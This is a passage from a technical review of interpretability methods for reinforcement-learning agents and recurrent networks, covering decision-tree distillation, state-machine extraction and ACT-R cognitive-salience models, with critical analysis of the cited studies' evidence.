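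A safety proof for an extracted tree doesn't automatically apply to the original network either. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in ordinary tests. A theorem-proving program then found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle wavered and could miss. They repaired the tree by adding a node and proved that the new version never loses, but the proof covers only the tree. The original network did not have this fault, and nobody knows whether it had others.

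The concepts in the main Pong experiment also covered the ball and the player's own paddle but not the opponent's. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues found in the agents they studied, the 769-node tree could not have represented this, and its perfect score would not have revealed the problem.

VIPER also needs the network to remain available to label new states in every round. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids this by fitting a simple policy, such as a linear formula, to a fixed set of recordings. It uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the network's usual choice. The paper gives the example of a financial trader, for whom buying or not buying makes little difference on most days and a great deal on a few. One part of the objective rewards the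 surrogate for choosing actions with a high advantage, and the other penalises any difference from the network's action probabilities, however little it affects the outcome. The second part matters for explanation because it pushes the surrogate to match the network's behaviour even when the choice of action matters little. The drawback is that the recordings contain only situations that the network itself reached, and this limited coverage is what leads to compounding error.

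### What remains readable in a tree with thousands of nodes

Trees can grow quickly when researchers ask for high fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that control a team of simulated drones, which move on a grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. Trees that allowed at most 10 tests in a row matched the networks' actions 91.2% of the time. Raising the limit to 15 tests increased the match to 97.9%, with about 1,800 internal nodes per tree, and raising it to 20 increased the match to 98.3%, with about 4,200.

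The formula in the first section adds λ times the surrogate's size to its disagreement rate, so the extra 2,400 nodes, which improve fidelity by 0.4 percentage points, are worthwhile only if λ is below two millionths. Giving the tree better features to test improved fidelity far more than adding nodes did. With the drones' 14 raw measurements, a tree with 15 levels of tests reached 78.2% fidelity, and adding 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it to 97.9%.

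A tree of 1,800 nodes is too large for a person to read and remember in full. At ten seconds a node, reading it would take five hours. But parts of it are still usable. Any single decision involves at most 15 tests, so the tree can give a short reason for one action. A program can count how often each feature is tested. Here, the distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of the tests. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest that auditors extract the branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. A computer can check the whole tree, however large it is.

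Each of these uses gives up something that made surrogates attractive. A path through the tree explains only one decision, and a count of features does not show what the drone does when a target is near. The extracted branches are the most promising because they answer a definite question, but someone has to check how closely the tree matches the network within those branches. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred close to another drone. The tree is more faithful than average in those situations only if drones spend more than 7% of their time that close together.

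An average fidelity of 97.9% also means that the trees and networks choose different actions about four times per drone in a 200-step episode. Farooq and Iqbal prove a worst-case bound on how much those differences could change the chance of a collision, but at this fidelity the bound is greater than 1, so it rules out nothing. They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. The trees' chance of a collision was close to the networks' (0.3% against 0.2%), but the trees captured all three targets less often (in 43.8% of episodes, against 48.2%).

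A small surrogate can be more faithful than a larger one. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compares a tree of 199 nodes with a forest of 100 trees and 190,628 nodes, both fitted to a network that operates switches in an electricity grid. The small tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%. This is probably because the training labels were drawn at random from the network's action probabilities, three for each state, so the same state could have conflicting labels. The small tree kept to the most frequent action, while the forest may have blurred the conflicting labels together. At the top of the small tree, a few checks on how substations were connected led to two switching actions that dominated the network's behaviour.

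A large tree can be pruned afterwards if much of it makes no difference. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves and then removed the branches that the agent used least, rerunning the tree each time to check that its reward had not fallen too far. They cut the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing reward. For a simulated moon lander, reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. The full tree earned about 90% of the network's reward, a version with 116 leaves earned 52%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Some of this variation may be chance, because results differed widely between episodes.

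Ringer and Tokic accept a cut to the tree if it still scores high enough, without checking whether it still acts like the network. In another version of the moon lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. That tree is a better controller, but a faithful copy of the network would have scored about as low as the network did. They also warn that the number of leaves only approximates readability, since a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure features. The section on explanations that people can use covers studies of readers.

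*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes that grow deeper only where this helps. With enough nodes, these trees earned close to the network's reward. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) replace the tree with a set of reference states. In any new situation, the surrogate applies the linear formula attached to the nearest one. The method adds reference states where the network's value estimates indicate that the current formula chooses poor actions. Each formula is simple, but "nearest to reference state 12" is not a concept people already use for the task, so the reader has to work out what the states in each region have in common.

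Even a perfect match between a surrogate and a network can be uninformative. *ReShap* (2026) measures how often trees and linear formulas agree with networks in several Atari games. It leaves out one result for Ms. Pac-Man and one for Road Runner because the recordings of those agents contained fewer than two different actions. A surrogate that always chose the same action would have matched them perfectly.

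### State machines for networks with memory

Trees choose an action from the current situation alone. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, after each item, so its answer can depend on items it read long before. The natural surrogate for such a network is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and is in one of them at any moment. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input, and each state has an output, such as "accept" or "reject".

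In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, a method for discovering such a machine by asking questions. Suppose a network controls the delivery robot's lid and reads a sequence of button presses and pauses. The lid opens at the first press, shuts at the second, opens at the third, shuts at the fourth, and then stays shut. An investigator who doesn't know this could work it out as follows.

1. Try short sequences. With no presses the lid is shut, with one it is open, with two it is shut again, and pauses make no difference.
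2. Build the smallest machine that fits the answers. It has two states, "open" and "shut", and each press switches between them.
3. Ask whether this machine is right about every possible sequence and, if it isn't, ask for a counterexample. Five presses will do: the machine predicts an open lid, and the lid is shut.
4. Use the counterexample to find states that need splitting, and go back to step 1.

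The process ends with five states, for zero, one, two, three, and four or more presses. The lid is shut after no presses and after two, but three more presses open it only in the first case. A test of this kind separates each pair of states in the finished machine.

Running the network answers the questions in step 1, but it can't answer the question in step 3 because there are infinitely many sequences to check. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) instead search for a sequence that the L* machine gets wrong. They build a second, rough machine by dividing the network's memory space into regions and treating each region as a state, starting with a single region. The program compares the two machines until it finds a sequence they classify differently, then runs the network on that sequence. If the L* machine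 was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough machine was wrong, the program splits one of its regions in two and starts again. It stops when the two machines classify every sequence the same way or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues first tested whether their method could recover a known machine from a network trained on that machine's language. It found the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven standard benchmark languages. They then generated 54 larger machines at random and trained a network on each one. The extracted machine exactly matched the original in 36 cases. Most of the other extractions ran out of time, but the machines they produced still tended to agree closely with the networks. The networks had learned their languages almost perfectly, which made the test easier than it would be with networks that behave less regularly.

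One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the search had still not produced a usable state machine, and the best candidate, with 134 states, did little better than chance on the training examples. The method failed to explain this network, but it showed that the obvious explanation ("it checks for email addresses") was false, which was not apparent from the test scores.

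Koul and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), building state machines from the memory of game-playing networks. They inserted small networks that compress the memory and the incoming features into short codes with only a few possible values per position, then trained the combined network further to restore the original behaviour. Each distinct memory code counts as a state, and a standard procedure merges states that lead to the same actions whatever happens next. In Pong, merging reduced one machine from 373 states to 3, and it still scored 21. Inspecting such a machine can reveal, for example, that an agent hardly uses its memory.

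Danesh and colleagues re-examined this method in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), using seven Atari games and three control tasks. They found that the merging step can join states with different meanings. For example, the robot might wait at a crossing either because a pedestrian is in the way or because the light is red, and in both cases move off when it gets the same "clear" signal. The two situations lead to the same actions, so the procedure merges them into one state that a reader might label "waiting". The smaller machine predicts the robot's behaviour as well as the larger one. But if the network represents the two situations differently, the merged machine has lost the information needed to support a claim about the network's categories.

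### Whose states are they?

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raised a more basic objection in the 1990s, when researchers were already extracting state machines by clustering similar memory values. Two states of a machine are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but clustering groups states by how close their values are. Kolen showed that closeness can be a very poor guide to whether two states are the same. He took a small network with three memory units and two possible outputs, A and B, and started it from a thousand points packed into a ball of radius 0.01. For a while all the points gave the same output, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range that the network can reach.

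Tiny differences in such a network keep growing, so no clustering, however fine, would have kept these points together. The extracted machine would have a state that sometimes leads to A and sometimes to B, as if by chance, although the network is deterministic. An observer would find it very hard to tell whether the right description was a random machine with a few states or a deterministic one with very many.

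In his second example, a white dot on a spinning wheel passes in front of an observer, who writes down at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of a run of r's, then a run of l's of almost the same length, and so on. A grammar for the sequences from wheels turning at many different speeds has to match two counts of any size, which no finite-state machine can do. If the observer adds a third zone in the centre, the grammar for the same wheels has to match three counts, which takes a still more powerful kind of machine. Kolen and Pollack had drawn the general conclusion in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that both the number of states a system appears to have and the kind of machine it appears to be can depend on how finely someone observes it.

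Kolen's objection applies to extraction when the state machine is supposed to explain the network. If an engineer trains a network only to obtain a state machine and then discards the network, it doesn't matter what the network was doing.

Query-based methods avoid much of this problem. L* defines states by their future outputs, as Kolen says any extraction method should. Weiss and colleagues divide up the memory space, but only to search for counterexamples. A bad division can waste time or let the search stop too early, but it can't add a false distinction to the final machine, because the machine separates two states only when the network has given different answers to some pair of sequences. Older methods lacked this protection. When Weiss and colleagues divided each memory unit's range in two, as a well-known method from 1996 does, they often got machines with more than 60,000 states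 for networks that a 10-state machine described almost perfectly.

The observer still chooses which symbols the network receives and where to draw the line between "accept" and "reject". A different line could give a different machine, as the third zone did for the wheel. The observer also decides in advance that the answer will be a finite-state machine. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, which no finite-state machine can do at every depth. Each counterexample made the extracted machine correct to one more level of nesting, and it had reached eight levels by the end. The number of states in such a machine depends on how long the search ran as well as on the network.

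The answer to Kolen also applies only to behaviour. L* always produces the smallest machine that fits, so it merges the two kinds of waiting, as Koul and colleagues' procedure does. Its states mark real differences in the network's behaviour, but that is not enough to support a category claim.

### State machines for transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which draw on the earlier text at every step, through many layers, instead of compressing it into a single fixed-size memory. Researchers have still extracted state machines from them. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes 2024 work in which researchers treated transformers as black boxes, approximated their step-by-step behaviour with a machine with continuous states, and then converted that machine into an ordinary finite-state machine.

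*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that for every encoder-decoder transformer running with limited numerical precision, one can construct a special kind of automaton that matches it bit for bit, except in the final step that turns scores into probabilities. But the automaton is no easier to read than the transformer, because each of its states is a string of bits that holds the transformer's current numbers. For a model that uses 512 numbers of 16 bits at each position, the string has more than 8,000 bits, and the number of possible states has over 2,400 digits.

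*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) points out that a finite-state machine can describe a grammar with nested structure, such as clauses inside clauses, if the nesting depth is limited, but the number of states grows exponentially with that depth. A transformer can avoid this growth by using its layers to handle one level of nesting after another. So when a researcher extracts a huge state machine from a network, the network's own method may still be compact and orderly, and a state machine may just be the wrong kind of surrogate.

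### Networks whose rules can be read off exactly

Some researchers have responded by changing the network. Das and Mozer, whose work Kolen discusses, built a recurrent network that groups its memory values into distinct clusters during training, so that there are real states to find. Recent work extends the idea from states to logical rules.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks whose weights end up as −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons give outputs between 0 and 1. With suitable whole-number offsets, each neuron then computes an operation of Łukasiewicz logic, a system in which statements can be partly true:

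x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

NOT x = 1 − x

A neuron that adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0 is therefore exactly an AND. If "pedestrian near" is true to degree 0.9 and "light is red" to degree 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.7. A program can go through the network neuron by neuron and write out the whole calculation as a formula. Because this formula is the network's own mechanism, there is no question of whether it is faithful to the network.

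On MONK-3, a classic exercise in classifying imaginary robots by their appearance, one network was converted into the formula "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", with an accuracy of 97.2%. The true rule has a second part, about robots with green jackets and swords, that covers exactly the missing 2.8%. Because the formula is exact, comparing it with the true rule shows what the network failed to learn.

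The hard part is getting the weights to whole numbers without ruining the network. Leandro compares three training methods on six small datasets. One converges quickly on well-structured problems but doesn't always reach whole numbers, another always reaches them and has the best overall accuracy, and the third fails when many features are relevant. Even with whole-number weights, some neurons match no single logical operation, so the program substitutes the closest formula it can find, and the result is still partly approximate.

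## Mirroring an agent with the ACT-R cognitive architecture

A surrogate can store past situations and predict an agent's next action from the ones most like the present. Rules, trees and state machines instead describe a network's behaviour in general terms. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the United States Military Academy have built such example-based surrogates with ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. They expected a model with human limits to give explanations that humans could follow. In one study, they concluded that an agent lacked a particular concept.

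### How ACT-R stores and recalls experience

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mental mechanisms, such as memory and attention, on which psychologists build models of particular tasks. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2018) describe ACT-R as a set of programmable mechanisms for predicting and explaining human behaviour.

The first is declarative memory, which holds facts and experiences as chunks, small records with named slots. If ACT-R were modelling the delivery robot, one chunk might be "pedestrian: near; light: red; action: stop". The second is a set of production rules, if-then rules that carry out skills, such as "if the recalled action is 'stop', then brake". When several rules apply at once, ACT-R uses the one with the highest utility. The surrogates described below rely almost entirely on declarative memory rather than production rules.

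ACT-R recalls chunks according to their activation. PyACTUp, a program from Carnegie Mellon that implements this part of the architecture, computes the activation of chunk i as

A_i = B_i + p_i + noise

The base level B_i is higher for experiences that are frequent and recent. If t_ij is the time since the chunk's j-th occurrence and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5, then

B_i = ln( Σ_j t_ij^(−d) )

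The term p_i handles partial matching. A chunk that differs from the current situation can still come to mind, but each difference lowers its activation. With S_ik for the similarity of slot k to the value sought, from 0 to 1, and μ for the size of the penalty,

p_i = −μ · Σ_k (1 − S_ik)

The probability of recalling chunk i then depends on how its activation compares with the others:

P_i = e^(A_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(A_j/τ)

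A higher temperature τ makes the recall probabilities P_i more even. The model can either take the most active chunk or blend them all. The blended value is an average weighted by recall probability, V = Σ_i P_i · o_i, where o_i is the value that chunk i holds in the slot of interest.

Suppose two chunks match the robot's current scene equally well. The first records the robot stopping and occurred twice, one minute ago and four minutes ago. The second records it driving on and occurred once, four minutes ago. With d = 0.5, the sums inside the logarithms are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the first chunk and 0.5 for the second. With τ = 1 and no noise, the recall probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If stopping counts as 1 and driving on as 0, the blended value is 0.75, which the model can use as the probability that the robot will stop.

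Instance-based learning is a theory of decision-making built on this kind of memory. According to the theory, people become skilled by accumulating cases and later recognising similar ones. PyIBL's *Internals*, the documentation of a program for building such models, describes an instance as the attributes of a choice combined with its result, so the model can choose the action with the best expected result. A surrogate doesn't need this last step because it copies actions from similar cases, whether or not they worked out well.

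### Why human limits might help

In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (2018), Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues argue for using ACT-R. A network can respond to any number of features at once, and an explanation that listed them all would not show the reader which ones mattered. ACT-R has human capacity limits, and the researchers argue that these will limit the explanations too. They also chose it because it leaves a readable trace of its steps and because its numerical equations can take a network's activity as input.

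The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because the surrogates dropped most of the human limits. In the 2018 model, one slot of each chunk holds 256 numbers, and the model compares them all at once, which no person could do. In later work on artificial agents, the group switched off the base level, which represents recency and frequency. Cranford, Somers and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making* that there was no reason to expect such an agent's memory to decay. Without the base level, the model takes a weighted average of similar cases, a common statistical method with no special connection to human memory. The explanations were short mainly because an expert had supplied a short vocabulary.

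### The agent that never went round

Somers and colleagues tested their approach on a small mission in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command military units. The agent had to move one unit to a beacon. Each scene contained one or both of two beacons, a green one worth little and an orange one worth more. As soon as the unit touched either, the game awarded the points and set up a new scene.

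The agent clicked on the orange beacon whenever there was one, and on the green beacon otherwise. This is a good strategy unless the green beacon lies on the straight line between the unit and the orange beacon. The unit then runs into the green beacon and collects the smaller reward. A competent human player would steer around the green beacon, but the agent never did.

There are at least two possible reasons. The agent might recognise that the path is blocked without knowing how to go round it, or it might lack the concept of blocking. To decide between them, the researchers looked at a layer of 256 units in the agent's network.

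1. They recorded the agent playing 50 two-minute games and sorted the scenes into four types: green only, orange only, both with a clear path, and both with a blocked path.
2. They stored up to ten memories of each type. Each memory had three yes/no slots (green, orange, blocking), the activity of the 256 units as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and an action. The action was the one an expert would choose: "select green", "select orange" or, for blocked scenes, "select around".
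3. In each new scene, the model compared the agent's current activity with the stored vectors and recalled the memory with the closest one. It ignored the three yes/no slots.
4. The recalled action served as the model's prediction of what the agent would do.
5. The model then stored a new memory, made of the current scene's labels and activity together with the recalled action.

The last step allows new categories to form. If the path is blocked but the closest vector comes from a scene with a clear path, the model retrieves "select orange" and stores it with the blocked path, a combination the expert never supplied. The researchers predicted this because they expected the network's activity to be much the same in both types of scene.

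The model predicted 70.09% of the agent's actions over 100 runs, each with ten episodes of about 25 scenes. The table shows how often the model chose each action, with its correct predictions in bold.

| Scene | Select green | Select orange | Select around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | **99.95%** | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Orange only | 3.63% | **88.39%** | 7.98% |
| Both, clear path | 0.18% | **49.04%** | 50.80% |
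| Both, blocked path | 0.17% | **36.04%** | 63.88% |

(The paper's text gives 89.39% for orange-only scenes, but the figure in its table, 88.39%, is the one that makes the row add up to 100%.)

The two most common new categories were "blocked path, select orange", which the model created 9.98 times per run on average, and "clear path, select around", which it created 10.00 times, the limit the researchers had set for each category. "Orange only, select around" appeared 5.48 times per run and "orange only, select green" 3.03 times, while the others were rare.

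Somers and colleagues concluded that the agent did not have the category "blocking". As a check, they used t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, keeping similar lists close together where possible. The map of the 256-unit layer had three clusters, for scenes with only the green beacon, only the orange beacon, and both. Within the third cluster, scenes with blocked paths and scenes with clear paths overlapped completely.

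### Did the agent lack the concept of blocking?

The model predicted the agent's actions badly. The rule "click orange if it is there, otherwise click green" would have predicted every one of them. The researchers say they meant to use the model's errors to learn whether the expert's concepts suited the network, not to fit the agent closely.

But low accuracy in blocked scenes is not evidence that the agent lacks the concept. If the layer had separated blocked from clear scenes perfectly, the model would have matched every blocked scene to a memory of another blocked scene, with the expert's action attached, and predicted a detour that the agent never made. Its accuracy would have been 0% in blocked scenes and 100% in clear ones. The model could be right about a blocked scene only by recalling a memory of a clear one, so the 36.04% reflects confusion between the two types of scene and would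 have been lower if the agent had the concept.

This follows from storing the expert's actions. If the memories had held the agent's own actions, every memory with an orange beacon would have included "select orange", and the model would have predicted well whether or not the network had a concept of blocking. The expert's actions in effect labelled the two-beacon memories as blocked or clear, so the model became a simple probe for that distinction.

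As a probe, the model gives a less clear result than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The model recalled memories by the layer's activity alone, so if that activity were no different in blocked and clear scenes, the model would predict detours equally often in both. But it predicted them in 63.88% of blocked scenes and 50.80% of clear ones. With thousands of scenes, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance. The layer therefore probably carried some information about blocking, or about something that tends to accompany it. For example, the orange beacon may be further away on average in blocked scenes, because there must be room for another beacon in between.

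Noise could also have hidden a clearer distinction. In scenes with only an orange beacon, which formed their own cluster on the map, the model still chose the wrong action 11.6% of the time. Somers and colleagues attribute these errors to noise in the similarity measure or in the network's own activity, and the same noise would obscure a finer distinction even more. The model also stored its own mistakes as new memories, which could cause further errors.

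A measure that adds up differences across all 256 units can miss a concept that only a few of them encode. Suppose one unit is a perfect detector, with the value 1 in blocked scenes and 0 in clear ones, while the other 255 vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The detector adds 1 to the squared distance between a blocked scene and a clear one. The other units add about 20, and this amount varies by about 2 between pairs of scenes. The closest memory would therefore often be of the wrong type, even though the detector alone would always distinguish the scenes. The t-SNE map uses distances between the same vectors, so it has the same weakness and does not provide an independent check.

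The choice of layer raises a further doubt, because blocking is a relation between positions and the researchers picked this layer partly because it was insensitive to position. The layer helps select the type of action, such as a click, while a separate branch selects where on the screen to click. If the network represented blocking anywhere, that branch would be an obvious place to look.

However, the same layer also feeds the network's estimate of future reward. Blocked scenes yielded less reward, so the concept would have been useful for that estimate. Comparing the reward estimates for blocked and clear scenes would have been an easy test. Running the model on a second agent that had learned to go round would also have tested whether the method detects the concept when it is present.

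The researchers also knew about the flaw before they built the model, because they had watched the agent fail to go round and inferred that it made no spatial judgement. The study therefore does not show that the method can discover an unknown gap in an agent's concepts. The evidence for their conclusion is one weak probe of one layer, though the conclusion may well be right, since an agent that never goes round has little need for the concept. The section on whether categories exist inside the network describes stronger tests.

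### Measuring which features influenced a choice

A year later, the group changed its method. In *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues filled the memory with the actions the agent took. They now aimed to predict the agent's actions and measure how strongly each named feature influenced the prediction. They call this influence cognitive salience. It resembles the saliency maps mentioned earlier, but it ranks concepts such as "orange beacon" instead of pixels.

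Salience is the rate at which the blended value V changes as one feature of the current situation changes. Let f_k be the current value of feature k, and v_ik its value in memory i. With recency and noise left out, the recall probability P_i depends only on how well memory i matches:

M_i = μ · Σ_k Sim(f_k, v_ik)  and  P_i = e^(M_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(M_j/τ)

Write g_ik for the rate at which the similarity Sim(f_k, v_ik) changes as f_k increases, and ḡ_k for the average of these rates over all memories, weighted by P. Differentiating P_i gives

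∂P_i/∂f_k = (μ/τ) · P_i · (g_ik − ḡ_k)

So when the feature increases, a memory becomes easier to recall if its match improves by more than the average. Since V = Σ_i P_i · o_i, the salience of feature k is

S_k = ∂V/∂f_k = (μ/τ) · Σ_i P_i · (g_ik − ḡ_k) · o_i

The stored outcome o_i has to appear in every term. Without it, the sum is Σ_i P_i · g_ik − ḡ_k · Σ_i P_i. The first part equals ḡ_k by definition and the probabilities sum to 1, so the result is ḡ_k − ḡ_k = 0 for every feature in every situation. The formula printed in the 2019 paper omits the outcome, while Cranford and colleagues and the PyACTUp documentation include it. The published saliences are not all zero, so the mistake was presumably in the printed formula and not in the program.

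Suppose the delivery robot has three memories. The features are how close the nearest pedestrian is and how dark the street is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping counts as 1 and going as 0. Similarity is minus the squared difference, so g_ik = 2(v_ik − f_k), and μ and τ are both 1. In the current scene, both features are 0.5.

| Memory | Closeness | Darkness | Action | g for closeness | g for darkness |
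|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | stop (1) | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | go (0) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | go (0) | −1 | +1 |

All three memories are equally far from the current scene, so each has a recall probability of 1/3, and the predicted chance of stopping is 1/3. The average g is −1/3 for both features. Only memory 1 has a non-zero outcome, so it alone contributes:

salience of closeness = 1/3 × (1 + 1/3) × 1 = 0.44

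salience of darkness = 1/3 × (−1 + 1/3) × 1 = −0.22

If the pedestrian were closer by 0.1, the predicted chance of stopping would rise by about 4 percentage points. Without the outcomes, the three closeness terms would be 4/9, −2/9 and −2/9, which add up to zero.

The rule "stop if a pedestrian is near" fits all three memories. Darkness still has a negative salience, as if it made the robot less inclined to stop, because none of the memories contains a pedestrian in the dark. If we add a fourth memory in which the robot stops for a pedestrian on a dark street, the salience of darkness becomes 0 and that of closeness rises to 0.5, even though the robot's network is the same. Salience therefore measures an influence within the surrogate, and it can change with the choice of memories.

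That choice mattered in the new version of the beacon study, where Somers and colleagues cut the recordings to 20 examples. In a blocked scene, the model correctly predicted that the agent would select the orange beacon. The orange beacon had the greatest influence on this selection. "Blocking" had a smaller, negative influence, and the green beacon's influence was also negative but smaller still. The researchers took these saliences and the lack of a detour as a sign that the agent had not formed the concept of blocking.

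These saliences don't support that conclusion. The agent selected the orange beacon whether or not the path was blocked, so blocking had no effect on its choice, yet the display showed blocking as more influential than the green beacon. That influence must have come from the surrogate. Since no stored memory contained a detour, the formula could only predict a value of zero for detours, which repeats what the recordings already showed. Salience is also an awkward measure for yes/no features, because it describes the effect of a slight increase in "blocking", and this vocabulary only describes a path as blocked or not blocked.

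### Packages and drones

The same paper applies the method to a faulty program that loads supplies onto a drone for lost hikers. The researchers wrote the faults themselves, so they could test whether the method recovers them. The program always loads food and communications equipment, never loads water, and handles first-aid kits correctly. The memory held all sixteen combinations of what a hiker might need.

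The researchers then asked about a hiker who needed food and first aid but no water. The model estimated 1 for food and communications, 0 for water and 0.68 for first aid. Although the estimate for water matched this hiker's needs, every feature had a salience of exactly zero for water, which suggests that the program would not load water even when a hiker needed it. The saliences for food and communications were also tiny, around 10⁻⁸, while the estimate for first aid depended almost entirely on the need for first aid.

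Here salience revealed a fault that could not be seen from the prediction alone. It was an easy case, with four features and every possible situation in memory, and an engineer could have found the fault by asking about a hiker who did need water. Blending also made the first-aid estimate less accurate. The true rule gives 1 whenever a hiker needs first aid, but the model gave 0.68 because it averaged in cases where no hiker needed it.

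This diagnosis relied on the absolute size of the saliences. PyACTUp divides them by their overall magnitude before reporting them, which puts them between −1 and 1. Values around 10⁻⁸ could then look as large as any others, which would hide how little a feature matters.

The last example in the paper is a trained network that flies a simulated drone to a hiker and drops a package. At each step, the drone has 15 possible moves, which combine five directions with three changes of altitude. One of its inputs is a picture of its surroundings, five columns wide. In the scene the researchers describe, four directions would lead to a crash, and only the fifth, diagonally to the left, would be safe. Salience was high for the columns with obstacles and low for the safe one. The researchers had not expected this, and took it to mean that the drone was avoiding danger rather than seeking safety.

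This result is hard to trust because the model numbered the moves and blended the numbers into an average. The average was 6.8, which rounds to 7, the safe move. But such an average may be meaningless. If half the similar memories contained move 2 and half contained move 12, the average would also be 7, even though the drone had not made move 7 in any of them. The saliences describe changes in this average, so numbering the moves differently could change them. The group had avoided blending in 2018 because actions are categories, and in its 2019 StarCraft example it gave each action its own value, which solves the problem.

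The drone also sometimes took strange routes or circled the hiker many times before dropping the package. The researchers say this behaviour needs explaining, but their example does not explain it. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), part of the wider drone project, reports a user study in which explanations had only a small effect on people's ability to judge which drone suited a mission.

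### A network and a person in the same game

*Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) reports the group's most thorough test of fidelity. The test used a game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which a player tries to reach a goal guarded by a predator. The predator chases the player when they are within two squares of each other, but returns to the goal if it strays more than three squares from it. A good player can wait two squares from the predator until it attacks, then slip past.

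The researchers recorded 500 games by a trained network and 500 by an expert human, who was one of the authors. They built a separate memory model for each player. Each memory consisted of eight features (the angle and distance to the goal and to the predator, and the distance to each wall) and the player's move: up, down, left, right or wait. The models used no information from inside the network.

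On the 20% of the data held back for testing, the model of the network predicted about 85% of moves and the model of the human about 75%. The researchers also ran a closed-loop test, in which each model played 500 games and continued from the results of its own moves. Each model reached the goal in 94% of its games, compared with 100% for the network and 98% for the human.

The models therefore did not suffer badly from compounding error. The researchers point out that many wrong predictions are harmless, since moving left then down leads to the same square as moving down then left. But similarly successful agents can behave differently, as with the cart-pole tree. The human tended to walk straight towards the predator before waiting, while the network tended to approach it diagonally.

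The models' paths over the last seven steps stayed close to those of their own players, which is better evidence because it compares how they played. A further test would be whether each model predicts its own player better than the other player. If the human's model predicted the network's moves as well as the human's, the models would mostly have captured what any good player does.

The same doubt applies to the saliences. One step before the network's model waited, the angle to the goal had the most influence on its move. When it waited, the distance to the predator had far more influence than before. But the researchers had programmed the predator to react at a distance of two squares, so anyone who used the baiting trick would wait at about that distance. The researchers expected similar saliences from the human's model. The explanation describes the strategy correctly but doesn't identify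 anything peculiar to this network.

Drawing on the StarCraft and grid studies, Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues argue in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (2021) that cognitive models can serve as common ground between people and artificial agents. If the same kind of model represents both, one can compare them feature by feature, find where they differ, and explain the agent's behaviour at those points. This would help people who need to know when the agent will do something unexpected.

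The shared form does not show that the two decide in the same way. ACT-R can only represent a player here as someone who recalls similar cases, whoever the player is. The network in the grid game has fixed weights and no store of past games, so it cannot be choosing moves by recalling them. The comparison supports claims about behaviour, such as the preference for a diagonal approach, but not claims about how the network chooses its moves.

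### Later uses of cognitive salience

In 2020, Cranford and colleagues applied the method to people. Their memory model imitated players in a hacking game who saw warnings, some false, that a computer was being monitored. When a warning appeared, it was less salient for simulated players who attacked at least 95% of the time than for more cautious ones. The researchers could compare this with real players' reports. In a separate study, about 23% of the people who attacked that often said they had ignored the warnings, and a model without the warning feature predicted such aggressive players better. Researchers could run the same simple check on a network by leaving out a feature and seeing whether predictions improve.

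The group then applied salience to detecting attacks on computer networks. The classifier in *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm* (Thomson, Cranford and colleagues, 2024) is itself an ACT-R memory model, so its saliences describe the system that makes the decisions. Trained on only one example of each of nine types of attack and nine examples of normal traffic, it distinguished attacks from normal traffic with about 70% accuracy. With 50 examples of each type, it reached 83%. A decision tree and a random forest trained on the full dataset reached nearly 96%.

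The saliences only partly agreed with the features that the random forest relied on. The number of bytes the sender transmitted ranked second in the forest but was not among the top 20 features in the memory model. Both rankings may be correct, since two classifiers can reach similar answers using different features. A memory model's saliences may therefore be a poor guide to a different classifier, even one trained on the same data.

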